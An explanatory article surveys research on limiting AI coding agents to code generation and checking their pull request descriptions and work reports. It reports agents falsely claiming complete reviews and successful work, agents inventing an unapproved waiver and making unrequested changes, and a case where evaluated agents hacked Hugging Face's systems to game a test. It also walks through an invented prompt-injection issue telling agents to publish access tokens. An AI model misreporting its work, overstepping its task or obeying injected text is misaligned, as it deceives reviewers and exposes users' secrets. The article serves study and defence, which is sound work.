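# Restricting AI coding agents to code generation and checking their explanations of generated code

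## Coding agents, their permissions and their explanations

A coding agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that repeatedly uses tools to read files, edit them and run commands until it finishes a programming task. A developer describes the task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug, and gets back changed code and a message about the change. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent are examples.

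Giving a program that much access raises the questions of how to restrict it to producing code and how to check its explanations of that code. Without restrictions, it might also delete files, send data out or alter systems nobody asked it to touch. The questions are related because other people run the code after the session ends, with their own permissions, and many of them know it only through its description. An agent in a sealed container can still write a harmful program, and a reviewer who believes a misleading description may approve it.

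### From completion to agents

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of code completion from early editor tools such as IntelliSense, which completed single words from the open file, to tools that learned from public code and could propose much more. GitHub (2021) presented the first version of Copilot as a tool for "suggesting whole lines or entire functions" while the developer typed. The OpenAI model behind it was named Codex, a name OpenAI later reused for its agent. A person had to accept a suggestion to add it to the code, and then run the code for it to have any effect.

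From late 2022, people could ask ChatGPT for code in plain language and copy the answer into their own files. Editors such as Cursor then let the model read the whole project and propose edits to several files at once. Agents that could run commands themselves came next.

Jha and colleagues sort these tools into six levels, L0 to L5, by what the tool may do without asking and what a person still approves. At L0 the person approves every suggestion before it enters the file. At L1 the person chooses which fragments to copy from a chat. At L2 the person reviews each set of edits as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. At L3 the tool also runs commands, tests and package installs, so a flaw can damage the developer's machine or a build server before any code reaches the shared project. At L4 the person no longer approves individual steps and reviews only the finished result. At L5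 the agent starts maintenance work on its own, and the person sets the policy and handles exceptions.

An agent's level of permission depends on its settings as much as on the product. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background, blocks those it rates as risky and lets the others proceed without asking the user. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, auto is the default starting mode for terminal sessions in recent versions. Users who want the old arrangement, in which nothing ran without a person's approval, must now select it.

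Many users would understand little of a diff anyway. The researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for accepting generated code with little inspection, and people with no programming background now build whole applications by conversation. An audit that Jha and colleagues cite found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 such applications. People who cannot read code have to rely mostly on the agent's own explanation of it.

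### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside OpenAI's command-line agent, and other coding agents follow much the same pattern. The developer types a request. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from that request, some standing instructions, a list of available tools and facts such as the current folder. The prompt also describes what the sandbox permits. (A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits the files, network and privileges of every process.)

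The model reads the prompt and returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something with specific arguments. For the shell tool, the arguments include a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model returns a message with no tool call, which ends the turn. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude Code to "fix the failing tests". Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again, with each result informing the next step.

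The model only outputs text, which the harness either acts on or rejects, so the model never reads or changes a file directly. This means ordinary software, which does not share the model's errors of judgement, can block an action before it happens. Describing the sandbox in the prompt does not by itself block anything, so the harness and the operating system have to enforce the restrictions.

Each turn ends with a message, such as Bolin's example "I added the architecture.md you asked for", although the main product is often the edited code on the user's disk. The same model writes the message and the code, and no step in the basic loop compares the two. In a long session, the message may also be based on an incomplete record, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and the harness replaces the history with a summary when the prompt grows too long. Anthropic warns that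 detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

### From diff to merged code

Developers keep a project's files and their history in a repository. To change something, a person or an agent works on a branch, a separate line of that history, and records the work there as commits. A pull request then proposes merging the branch into another one, usually the main version of the project. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes pull requests as a way for collaborators to catch problems before a change reaches the main branch.

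GitHub's *Pull requests* documents a layout that gives reviewers one tab for the written description and discussion, another for the diff, and a third for the results of automated tests and builds. Once the change has the required approvals and passes the required checks, someone merges the branch into the project's main version. Everyone who builds from that version afterwards gets the new code.

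Coding agents have changed who writes pull request descriptions. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a developer using an assistant in the editor still creates the branch, writes the commit messages, opens the pull request and describes it. The cloud agent creates the branch, writes the commit messages and pushes the commits itself. It also summarises its changes and updates the description of any pull request it has opened, though GitHub leaves users responsible for checking the result. A developer who wrote the description had at least handled the change, whereas with an agent the reviewer may be the first person to look at the code or the description.

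The following example is invented. A developer asks an agent to retry failed uploads. The existing function makes a single attempt by calling `send`, which raises the error `UploadFailed` whenever an upload does not go through. The agent replaces it with this:

```python
def upload(path, token):
    retries_left = 3
    while True:
        try:
            return send(path, token)
        except UploadFailed:
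            with open("upload.log", "a") as log:
                log.write(f"{path} failed, token={token}\n")
            if retries_left == 0:
                raise
            retries_left -= 1
```

When an upload fails, the function retries it up to three times, then returns the same error as before. Each failure also writes the access token, the secret string that authorizes the upload, to `upload.log`. Anyone who can read the log can copy the token and use it while it remains valid. The logging need not be malicious, since recording the arguments of a failed call is a common debugging practice. But the agent's entire pull request description is "Retries failed uploads up to three times," which doesn't mention the logging.

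### Three meanings of "restricted to code generation"

Restricting an agent to code generation can mean restricting the requests it accepts, so that the model answers programming requests and refuses everything else. This practice is called scoping. Claude Code is not scoped this way, since Anthropic offers it for anything a user can do from the command line, including writing documents and researching topics. Refusing to write certain programs is also different from scoping. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the company trained the first Codex agent to refuse requests for malicious software, which rules out some code but doesn't confine the model to programming. Scoping limits the subjects an agent will work on, but not the actions it can take. A scoped agent could still accept a request to write and run a script that deletes last year's backups, because that is a coding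 request.

The phrase can also mean that the only effect the agent can have is to produce a patch, a proposed change to the code. The 2025 Codex agent came close to this. Each task ran in its own isolated cloud container, with a copy of the user's repository and no internet access. The agent could edit files and run commands inside the container. According to OpenAI, the user then either turned the resulting diff into a pull request or copied it out for local testing.

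Copilot's cloud agent has similar limits. It can push commits to only one branch of one repository and never directly to the default branch. It works behind a firewall by default, and a person with write access must approve the automated workflows triggered by its pull requests before they run. Both companies chose to fall somewhat short of the ideal. Less than three weeks after the launch, OpenAI began letting users turn on internet access, and GitHub lets customers customise or disable the firewall.

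A narrower demand is that the agent make only the changes its current task needs. This follows the security principle of least privilege, which says that a program should hold only the permissions its current job requires. An agent confined to one branch can still rewrite any file on it, including the login code and build scripts, even if the task is only to add a retry. To prevent this, a person or a program has to work out from the request which files and actions the task needs. That takes more judgement than isolating the agent in a container, and the answer changes with every task.

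The upload patch is acceptable under all of these meanings except the one that requires changes to fit the task, because a retry does not need the line with the token. A scoped model would have accepted the request because it was a request for code, and a sealed container would have let the result through because the agent produced only a patch. Enforcing the task requirement with file-by-file permissions would still miss the problem, because the line is inside the function the agent had to edit.

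### What an explanation can be about

An explanation here means a natural-language statement of what code or a code change does, such as a comment, a pull request description or an answer to a question. Agents mix these statements with reports of their own work and reasons for their choices, often in the same paragraph. A reader needs different evidence to check each.

Some claims in an agent's explanation, such as "Retries failed uploads up to three times", describe what the code does. A reviewer can check this one by reading the function, or by running it against a server that always fails and counting the attempts.

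A sentence like "I ran the test suite and everything passed" describes what the agent did. A reader can't verify it from the code, because an agent that skipped the tests could have written the same code, but a reader can check it against a log. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine, and every commit message from Copilot's cloud agent links to the session logs. The standing instructions that OpenAI published for its first Codex agent require the agent to cite evidence in its final response when it prepares a pull request. It must cite files and line numbers for statements about code changes, and terminal output for statements about tests.

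Logs have weaknesses too. A passing test shows only that whatever it exercises worked. The agent's commands could also, in principle, alter a log kept as a plain text file on the machine where they run.

An agent may also explain why it chose its code. Suppose the agent had added: "I chose three retries because the server usually recovers within seconds." Someone could measure how fast the server recovers, but neither the code nor the log would show whether that consideration actually led the model to choose three. The log may include reasoning that the model wrote out along the way, but *Position* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which such reasoning did not match the model's behaviour. This short position paper, which reports no measurements of its own, calls for coding systems to supply justifications that agree with the code and reflect the system's internal process.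 Agreement with the code is easier to check, because the code is available for comparison, while the process that produced it can't be inspected in the same way.

Two properties matter most when someone checks an explanation against code. An explanation is *sound* if everything it states is true of the code, and *complete* if it leaves out no behaviour that matters to the reader's decision. The upload description is sound, because the function does retry failed uploads up to three times. But it is incomplete, because it doesn't mention the token, and a developer who knew about it would very likely reject the patch.

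An explanation can be sound without being complete, and vice versa. "Retries failed uploads five times and writes the access token to a log file" discloses the leak but gives the wrong number of retries. An empty description is sound because it makes no false claims. Pasting in the code would leave nothing out, but it wouldn't explain anything.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) uses "soundness" in nearly this sense, for how truthful an explanation is to the machine-learning model it describes. It uses "completeness" differently, for how well an explanation carries over to cases beyond the original one. It also calls for explanations succinct enough not to overwhelm the reader, which is a good reason to define completeness here by the reader's decision and not by everything the code does. For example, the upload function retries without a pause. A developer fixing a small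 desktop program may not care, but the operator of a busy server might care a lot, since many clients retrying at the same time can make an outage worse.

To check an explanation for soundness, a checker goes through each of its statements. To check for completeness, the checker has to search the code for anything the explanation omits, then judge whether the particular reader would have wanted to know it.

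## What goes wrong when agents write, review and describe code

The code in the upload patch leaked a token, and the patch's description didn't mention the leak. Researchers have looked for both kinds of fault in real agents' work. The rates they report range from under 2% to more than a third, largely because the researchers count different things.

### Defects in the code

Researchers who tested GitHub Copilot in 2021 concluded that about 40% of the code it generated contained vulnerabilities, according to *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026). This is the best-known figure, but it is out of date because that version of Copilot completed code inline and could not run or test what it had written.

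Shafique and colleagues also cite a more recent project that had agents add features to existing code bases and then ran known exploits against the result. The best agent produced a correct and secure solution 23.8% of the time. The project covered only memory safety, which is whether a program can read or write memory it shouldn't. A patch could also fail by not working, so the other 76.2% is not a vulnerability rate.

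Their own experiment came out far better for the agents. They had Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, rebuild ten standard Linux utilities in C, including the file viewer `less` and `make`, which builds software from source code. The agents worked from the manuals and could not read the existing source code or run the existing programs. They first turned each manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests. They then produced a design, wrote the code, and audited it for missing features and then for security flaws, making repairs after each audit. A person settled whatever the manual left unclear.

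Shafique and colleagues then ran the new and the standard versions through fuzz testing, which feeds a program random input and watches for crashes and hangs. About 12 gigabytes of the input was purely random. The rest came from AFL++, a tool that tracks which parts of a program each input reaches and uses that to choose which inputs to mutate further. The team found 24 distinct failures, 19 in the standard utilities and 5 in the AI-written ones. Three of those five came from code libraries that both versions use.

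That is a good result for closely supervised agents, though part of it comes from the new programs doing less. The standard command shell, `dash`, crashed on an odd nesting of two constructs that the AI-written version rejects as a syntax error. The AI-written file-transfer client never sets a locale (the language and character settings), which avoids one crash but also makes it silently discard non-ASCII characters typed at its prompt.

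Fuzz testing also can't detect a feature that silently does nothing. During development, the new `less` accepted eleven command-line options but ignored them, and it still passed four audits and 1,217 of 1,221 tests. The new `make` passed every test the agents had written for it and went through more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this by trying to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages with it, and fixing it took about another week. They concluded that verification was the limiting factor for large programs, because generating the code had become the easy part.

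Another way to look for bad code is to count changes that are later undone. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, examined 33,580 pull requests from five agents and found that 2.66% contained at least one commit that undid an earlier one. The share ranged from 0.7% for OpenAI Codex to 7.6% for GitHub Copilot. Someone can add such a commit while a pull request is still open, so 2.66% isn't quite the share of agent changes that projects accepted and later removed. It also excludes defects that nobody has noticed.

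Rejection is a poor measure of technical failure in agent pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) sorted 353 rejected agent pull requests by hand and found visible technical failure, such as failing tests, in only 126 (35.7%). Another 110 were rejected for workflow reasons, and the remaining 117 had no reason recorded in their history.

### Acting beyond the task

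Agents also do things nobody asked for, usually in mundane ways. When Oukay and colleagues sorted 500 reverting commits by cause, the most common category was unintended side effects and overengineering, at 22.33%, followed by code that did the wrong thing, at 22.13%. In the Linux utilities experiment, agents sometimes skipped a feature on the grounds that it had a waiver, although the plan contained no waiver and the human operator, whose decision it was, had approved none.

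A far more serious case occurred in 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, in an environment that should have been isolated. According to the summary in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), the agents coordinated to hack the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to game the evaluation. Smyth and colleagues treat this as an extreme case of agents pursuing the appearance of success instead of success itself.

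These agents were taking a security test, so the case doesn't show how often an agent fixing a bug will stray this far. But the isolation did not stop them from reaching another company's systems.

### How prompt injection reaches an agent

Outsiders can also push an agent beyond its task through prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or tool output that the model takes as an instruction even though the user didn't give it. The way the harness builds the prompt exposes coding agents to this.

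Jha and colleagues report that the prompt can hold source files, reported issues, configuration, compiler messages and instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, which a project keeps to guide agents, as well as the developer's request. People other than the developer wrote much of this. In a public project, anyone with an account may be able to file an issue, and a package that the agent installs may come from a stranger.

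Suppose, to take an invented case, that somebody files an issue titled "Uploads fail on large files". The last paragraph tells any automated tool working on the issue to print the machine's access tokens and paste them into a public comment, so that the maintainers can reproduce the fault. A developer then asks an agent to fix the issue:

1. The agent fetches the issue, and the harness appends the text to the prompt.
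2. The model receives a single block of text containing both the developer's request and the stranger's paragraph. It may have learned to give them different weight, but nothing in the mechanism forces it to.
3. If the model goes along with the paragraph, it returns a tool call that prints the tokens, followed by another that posts the comment.
4. The harness receives two well-formed commands and, unless some rule forbids them, runs them with whatever permissions the agent holds.

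An attacker only needs to write somewhere the agent will read, provided that the agent can access something worth stealing and can send it out. At L2 of the autonomy scale, a developer would see a proposed edit before it took effect, whereas at L4 the commands run without anyone reviewing them.

Injected text can also reach the agent during a session, because the output of every command goes back into the prompt. Even if the repository is clean, a hostile instruction may arrive in an error message or a downloaded manual. Some systems also keep notes between sessions, and injected text that gets into those notes can affect later work unrelated to the original issue.

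Ordinary software has a related weakness, which an agent in the Linux utilities experiment found in the file-transfer client. The client printed a server's replies straight to the user's terminal, so a malicious server could send control codes that the terminal would execute as commands. Programmers can fix this by filtering out the control codes, which form a known list, but no such list exists for English sentences that a model might follow as instructions. Jha and colleagues found that most defences against the threats in their survey rely on the model's own judgement, which is why some researchers want to derive the agent's permissions from its task instead.

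### What AI reviewers miss

Many teams now have a second model review code before it is merged. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much such a reviewer catches. The study used 526 C and C++ functions, about half of them vulnerable. Several models received the functions one at a time and classified each as vulnerable or not.

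| Model | Vulnerable functions caught | Harmless functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.1% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.8% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 8.5% |

Newer models have come out since, and a reviewer in a real project would see more than one function. Half the functions in the test were vulnerable, but the share in real code is smaller, which changes the trade-off between missed flaws and false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 functions were vulnerable, GPT-5.5 would catch about five of them at these rates and raise 171 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch nine or ten, but a person would have to pick them out from nearly 600 harmless functions. Conventional analysis tools err toward missing flaws instead. Semgrep, which matches code against fixed rules, raised no false alarms in this test but caught only 0.4% of the vulnerable functions.

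A model can describe the relevant behaviour and still reach the wrong verdict. One function in the study read from a table with no check in the visible code that the position was within the table's bounds. GPT-5.4 judged the function harmless, but when asked only to describe how it used memory, the model pointed out the missing check. Overall, GPT-5.4's catch rate fell from 45.5% to 39.8% when it received its own descriptions. However, a separate classifier that Trad and colleagues trained reached 67.9% accuracy with the code alone and 75.5% with GPT-5.4's descriptions added, so the descriptions contained useful information.

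An agent asked to review a whole repository may not open all the files. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a go/no-go decision on releasing a payments service. The files for each job were few enough for every model to read at once. The agents also had to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers then checked the transcripts using a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

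In 67.9% of 1,140 review runs, the agent skipped at least one file. Claude Fable 5, the best model on this measure, covered every file in 47 of 100 runs. Agents explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, which makes 80.4% misleading. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the reports into these groups using the researchers' list of the files each agent had missed. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed those defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

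Repeating the review helps, but only to a degree. In the Linux utilities experiment, four rounds of audit failed to notice that a `grep` option was missing before a later round found it. Another round reported a fault that didn't exist, an agent changed the code to fix it, and the next audit reversed the change. The main coding and auditing agents all ran on Opus 4.8, which raises the suspicion that a model is too lenient when it reviews work like its own. Shafique and colleagues had no auditor from another developer for comparison, so their results can't confirm this or rule it out.

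It is also unclear how far a confident description can sway an AI reviewer. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collects some evidence from related settings. Models that grade other models' work can rely on surface signals such as a confident closing sentence. In one training project, a model that predicted tool outputs learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its grades without making it more accurate. But when researchers submitted the same persuasive but empty answer to every question in a benchmark, a GPT-4 judge preferred it less than 1% of the time. None of these experiments tested how an AI code reviewer responds to a misleading pull request description.

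### The load on human reviewers

Human reviewers are supposed to catch what the models miss, but they have more to read than before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

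The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews with a written comment dropped from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while approvals without a comment held steady at around half.

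The company's code didn't visibly get worse. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Growth in the total number of pull requests makes the revert share smaller, and neither measure detects security holes or code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, which probably made it an easy case.

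In a survey with 239 respondents, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily reduce this work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers of projects that adopted Copilot's reviewer then reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each.

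It is hard to establish whether people review agents' code less than other people's code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.38% of agent pull requests in popular repositories, though a maintainer can read a change without recording a review. Agents wrote 71.58% of the review comments on the agent pull requests that had any. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points between human review of AI and other pull requests at organisations that develop AI, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

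*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to around 14%, about the same as for human pull requests. However, the developer who started the agent is often the only person to look at the result, and it is debatable whether that developer is a reviewer or an author checking their own work. The paper reports that whether agent pull requests get more or less independent review than human ones depends only on whether that developer is counted as a reviewer.

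### Descriptions that don't match the change

A reviewer with twice the load will lean more on the description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, tried to measure how often that is a mistake. They took 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents, all from repositories with more than 100 stars on GitHub, and gave each a score for how well its title and description fitted the change:

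`similarity = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type`

Scope measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code that changed. The file-type term checks whether the agent edited the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The task-type term compares the description's wording with the pull request's label, such as "bug fix". The file-type term has the largest weight because it is the easiest to verify.

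Two of the researchers read 600 pull requests and marked each description as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. They used these labels to set a cut-off of 0.61 and flagged everything that scored below it. If each term in the score runs from 0 to 1, a description that completely fails the file-type check can score at most 0.6 and is always flagged, while one that fails only on scope can still score 0.7 and pass.

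The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, as having misaligned descriptions. On the hand-marked sample its precision was 0.742, meaning that the researchers had marked about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged as not misaligned. Its recall was 0.548, so it missed nearly half of the misaligned ones. The strict count also treated partial alignment as alignment. An alternative method that compared the texts with a language-model embedding flagged 60% of all pull requests, with a precision of 0.083. The 1.7% is best taken as a rough proxy, which is how Gong and colleagues describe their score.

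The proxy also has a more basic limit, because it doesn't check what the code does. "Retries failed uploads up to three times" is a reasonable length for a small patch, mentions no files that the agent left unchanged and sounds like the task. The score would probably not flag it, with or without the token, even if the code did no such thing.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted otherwise |
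|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

Overall, projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The gap alone doesn't show that reviewers punish bad descriptions, because Copilot accounts for 234 of the 406 flagged cases, and projects accepted almost none of those. Without Copilot, the figures in the table give acceptance rates of about 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the others. Flagged pull requests were still less likely to be accepted in a statistical model that controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But the difference was not statistically significant for Cursor, Claude Code or Devin individually, and Claude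 Code had only two flagged cases.

Gong and colleagues classified 432 partially aligned or misaligned cases by hand. In 45.4% the description claimed changes that the agent never made, in 22.0% it understated the change, and in 18.8% it was a placeholder or boilerplate. Among Copilot's cases, 74.0% claimed changes that were missing. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look out for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Some of Copilot's mismatched pull requests were therefore probably abandoned drafts that described work the agent had planned but never did. Projects would have rejected these for lack of code, whatever the description said. The percentages also overrepresent the kinds of mismatch that the score can detect, because many of the 432 cases came from the flagged group.

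Models can describe code very accurately under other conditions. Trad and colleagues audited 210 descriptions that GPT-5.4 had written for their vulnerability study, seven for each of 30 functions. Each description covered one aspect of the function, such as memory use or control flow. One reviewer rated 205 fully correct and the other 209, and they rated the rest partially correct. For a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, the counts were only 122 and 138. These ratings cover only whether the descriptions were correct in what they said, because the reviewers judged separately whether they left out relevant behaviour.

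GPT-5.4 had an easier task than an agent writing up a pull request. It was asked a specific question about a single function, and it had no work of its own to report. Its instructions required it to stick to the visible code and to list anything it couldn't see as missing context.

### False reports of finished work

Agents do much worse when they report on their own work. Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from a random sample of real conversations between developers and coding agents, comparing each report with the record of what the agent had done before writing it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). That is more than twenty times the rate at which Gong and colleagues flagged pull requests, but Yang and colleagues checked individual claims against the session record and counted a whole report if even one claim was unfaithful. They also counted claims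 that went further than the evidence, some of which may have been true. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

They also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated the agent's success. In one case, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only then that its new routine discarded every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had described its edit accurately but wrongly claimed that it worked.

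Resolving a challenged claim took another 4.3 messages from the user on average, and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time. Such data don't show the consequences of false claims that nobody challenges.

Reports of testing need the same care. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compares the builders' final reports with the records of their work. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The tests may well have passed on an earlier version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own records showed one of them scoring 36 and 22. It also left out four regressions it had recorded for the version it delivered.

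Nine reports in the benchmark conflicted with the records, and all nine described the work as complete. Another 21 reports described partial completion or failure, and none of them conflicted with the records.

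## Limiting the model to coding requests

Supporters of scoping, which limits a model to requests of a chosen kind, argue that the purpose of a deployment should determine what the model answers. A company that offers a coding assistant wants it to help with code, so in their view the model should refuse to write a poem or answer a physics question, whoever asks, even if the answer would be harmless.

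Yunis, Huo and colleagues at IBM Research made this case in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024). They cited shopping bots that gave coding advice and assistants that prompt injection had diverted from their tasks. They also warned that when a model is one step in a longer process, distracting it can cause errors in later steps.

Deployers also have commercial and legal reasons to limit the model to coding requests. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders can use a bot without topic limits as a free general-purpose model at the deployer's expense. A deployer with a legal duty to validate the model will struggle to do so if it answers questions on any subject. According to *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), even a correct answer can break the rules, for example if a help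 feature in clinical research software recommends a treatment.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) argue in *OffTopicEval* that an agent that answers a harmless question its instructions forbid can't be trusted with more complex rules. That inference is shaky because Yunis and colleagues observed that models trained to refuse dangerous requests still answered irrelevant ones. A model that answers off-topic questions may therefore still refuse dangerous ones.

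### Five ways to scope a model

The easiest method to set up is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the harness places before the user's request. IBM's system prompt listed the kinds of task the model should answer and told it to reply "I cannot answer that" to anything else. This method requires no training, but the model may still follow the user's text instead of the system prompt.

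Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example requests, with correct answers to wanted requests and the fixed refusal for unwanted ones. Preference training gives the model two answers to each request and trains it to favour the correct answer if the request is wanted and the refusal if it is not.

A probe is a classifier that uses a model's activations without changing the model. Activations are lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text, and they encode information about that text. The IBM team averaged each layer's activations over the whole request, joined the averages and trained a small neural network to use them to accept or reject the request.

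Circuit breakers also work on activations, but they change the model. Other researchers had designed them to block dangerous requests, and the IBM team adapted them to block irrelevant ones. Let `h(x)` be the original model's activations for a request `x` at certain chosen layers, and `h'(x)` the activations of the model being trained. For a wanted request `a` and an unwanted request `r`, training minimises `L`:

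```
L_accept = ‖h(a) − h'(a)‖²
L_reject = max(0, cos(h(r), h'(r)))
L        = α(t) · L_accept + β(t) · L_reject
```

The first term is the squared distance between the old and new activations for a wanted request. Minimising it keeps the model handling those requests as before. The second term uses the cosine between the old and new activations for an unwanted request, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising this term turns the new activations until they are at right angles to the old ones, and the `max` stops the term from falling further if they turn past that point. The weights `α` and `β` change during training.

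This disrupts the model's output on unwanted requests, often producing gibberish. When the IBM team asked a model limited to sentiment analysis to write a letter to its younger self, it produced "words words TV" and then repeated "TV" over and over. The researchers counted this as a refusal, but a real product would have to detect the gibberish and show the user a proper message.

### How well the methods worked

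Yunis and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The experiment closest to coding used Mistral-7B-Instruct. The wanted requests, labelled "Math and Programming", were program execution tasks and simple maths word problems. The unwanted requests used in training covered sentiment analysis, toxic language detection, summarisation, text completion, story writing and dialogue. The team then tested the model on new requests of those kinds, and on kinds of general questions and instructions that were not in its training.

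| Method | Wanted requests refused | Unwanted requests refused (kinds used in training) | Unwanted requests refused (other kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 26% | 100% | 64% |

With only the system prompt, the model answered about two thirds of the unwanted requests and refused some wanted ones. After fine-tuning, it refused no wanted requests, but it refused only about half of the unwanted requests of unfamiliar kinds. With circuit breakers, it refused nearly all of those, but it also refused as many wanted requests as with the system prompt alone, and the circuit breakers were hard to tune. The researchers recommended fine-tuning or a probe in most cases, and circuit breakers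 when the training data includes few kinds of unwanted request.

The "Math and Programming" label is misleading, because the program execution tasks don't involve writing programs. The model gets a description of a function and has to give its result, as if it were told to reverse the list `[1, 2, 3]`. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to tell a few narrow kinds of task apart, but not how often an agent limited to coding requests would refuse a legitimate one, such as a question about a software licence or a vague bug report.

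When the team also tried to trick the scoped models, circuit breakers and probes generally held up better than system prompts and fine-tuning, though no method was close to perfect. Circuit breakers may be harder to trick because they changed the activations throughout a request, whereas fine-tuning and preference training changed only those near the end.

Newer models follow system prompts much better. Lei and colleagues used system prompts alone to create 21 single-purpose agents, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and gave them exam questions unrelated to their jobs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, leading models in 2025, refused at least 95% of these questions and accepted nearly 95% or more of the on-topic ones. Smaller models were less reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, refused only 7.9% of the off-topic questions.

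### Learning from wanted requests only

All the IBM methods except the system prompt need examples of unwanted requests, and nobody can collect examples of everything a user might ask. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) avoids this problem by training a gate only on wanted requests.

One method uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that translate a layer's activations into a short list of active features from a large dictionary. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as "terms related to business acquisitions". For each request, the method discards features that are common in all kinds of text and keeps the ten strongest at each layer. It learns from examples of wanted requests which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next. A new request gets a high anomaly score if its features follow one another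 in unusual ways, and the system can refuse it or send it to another agent.

Shaheen and Mendelson tested the gate on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They compared it with an established method that measures how much more probable a text becomes after the model is fine-tuned on wanted examples. The established method did better when the unwanted texts came from a completely different source.

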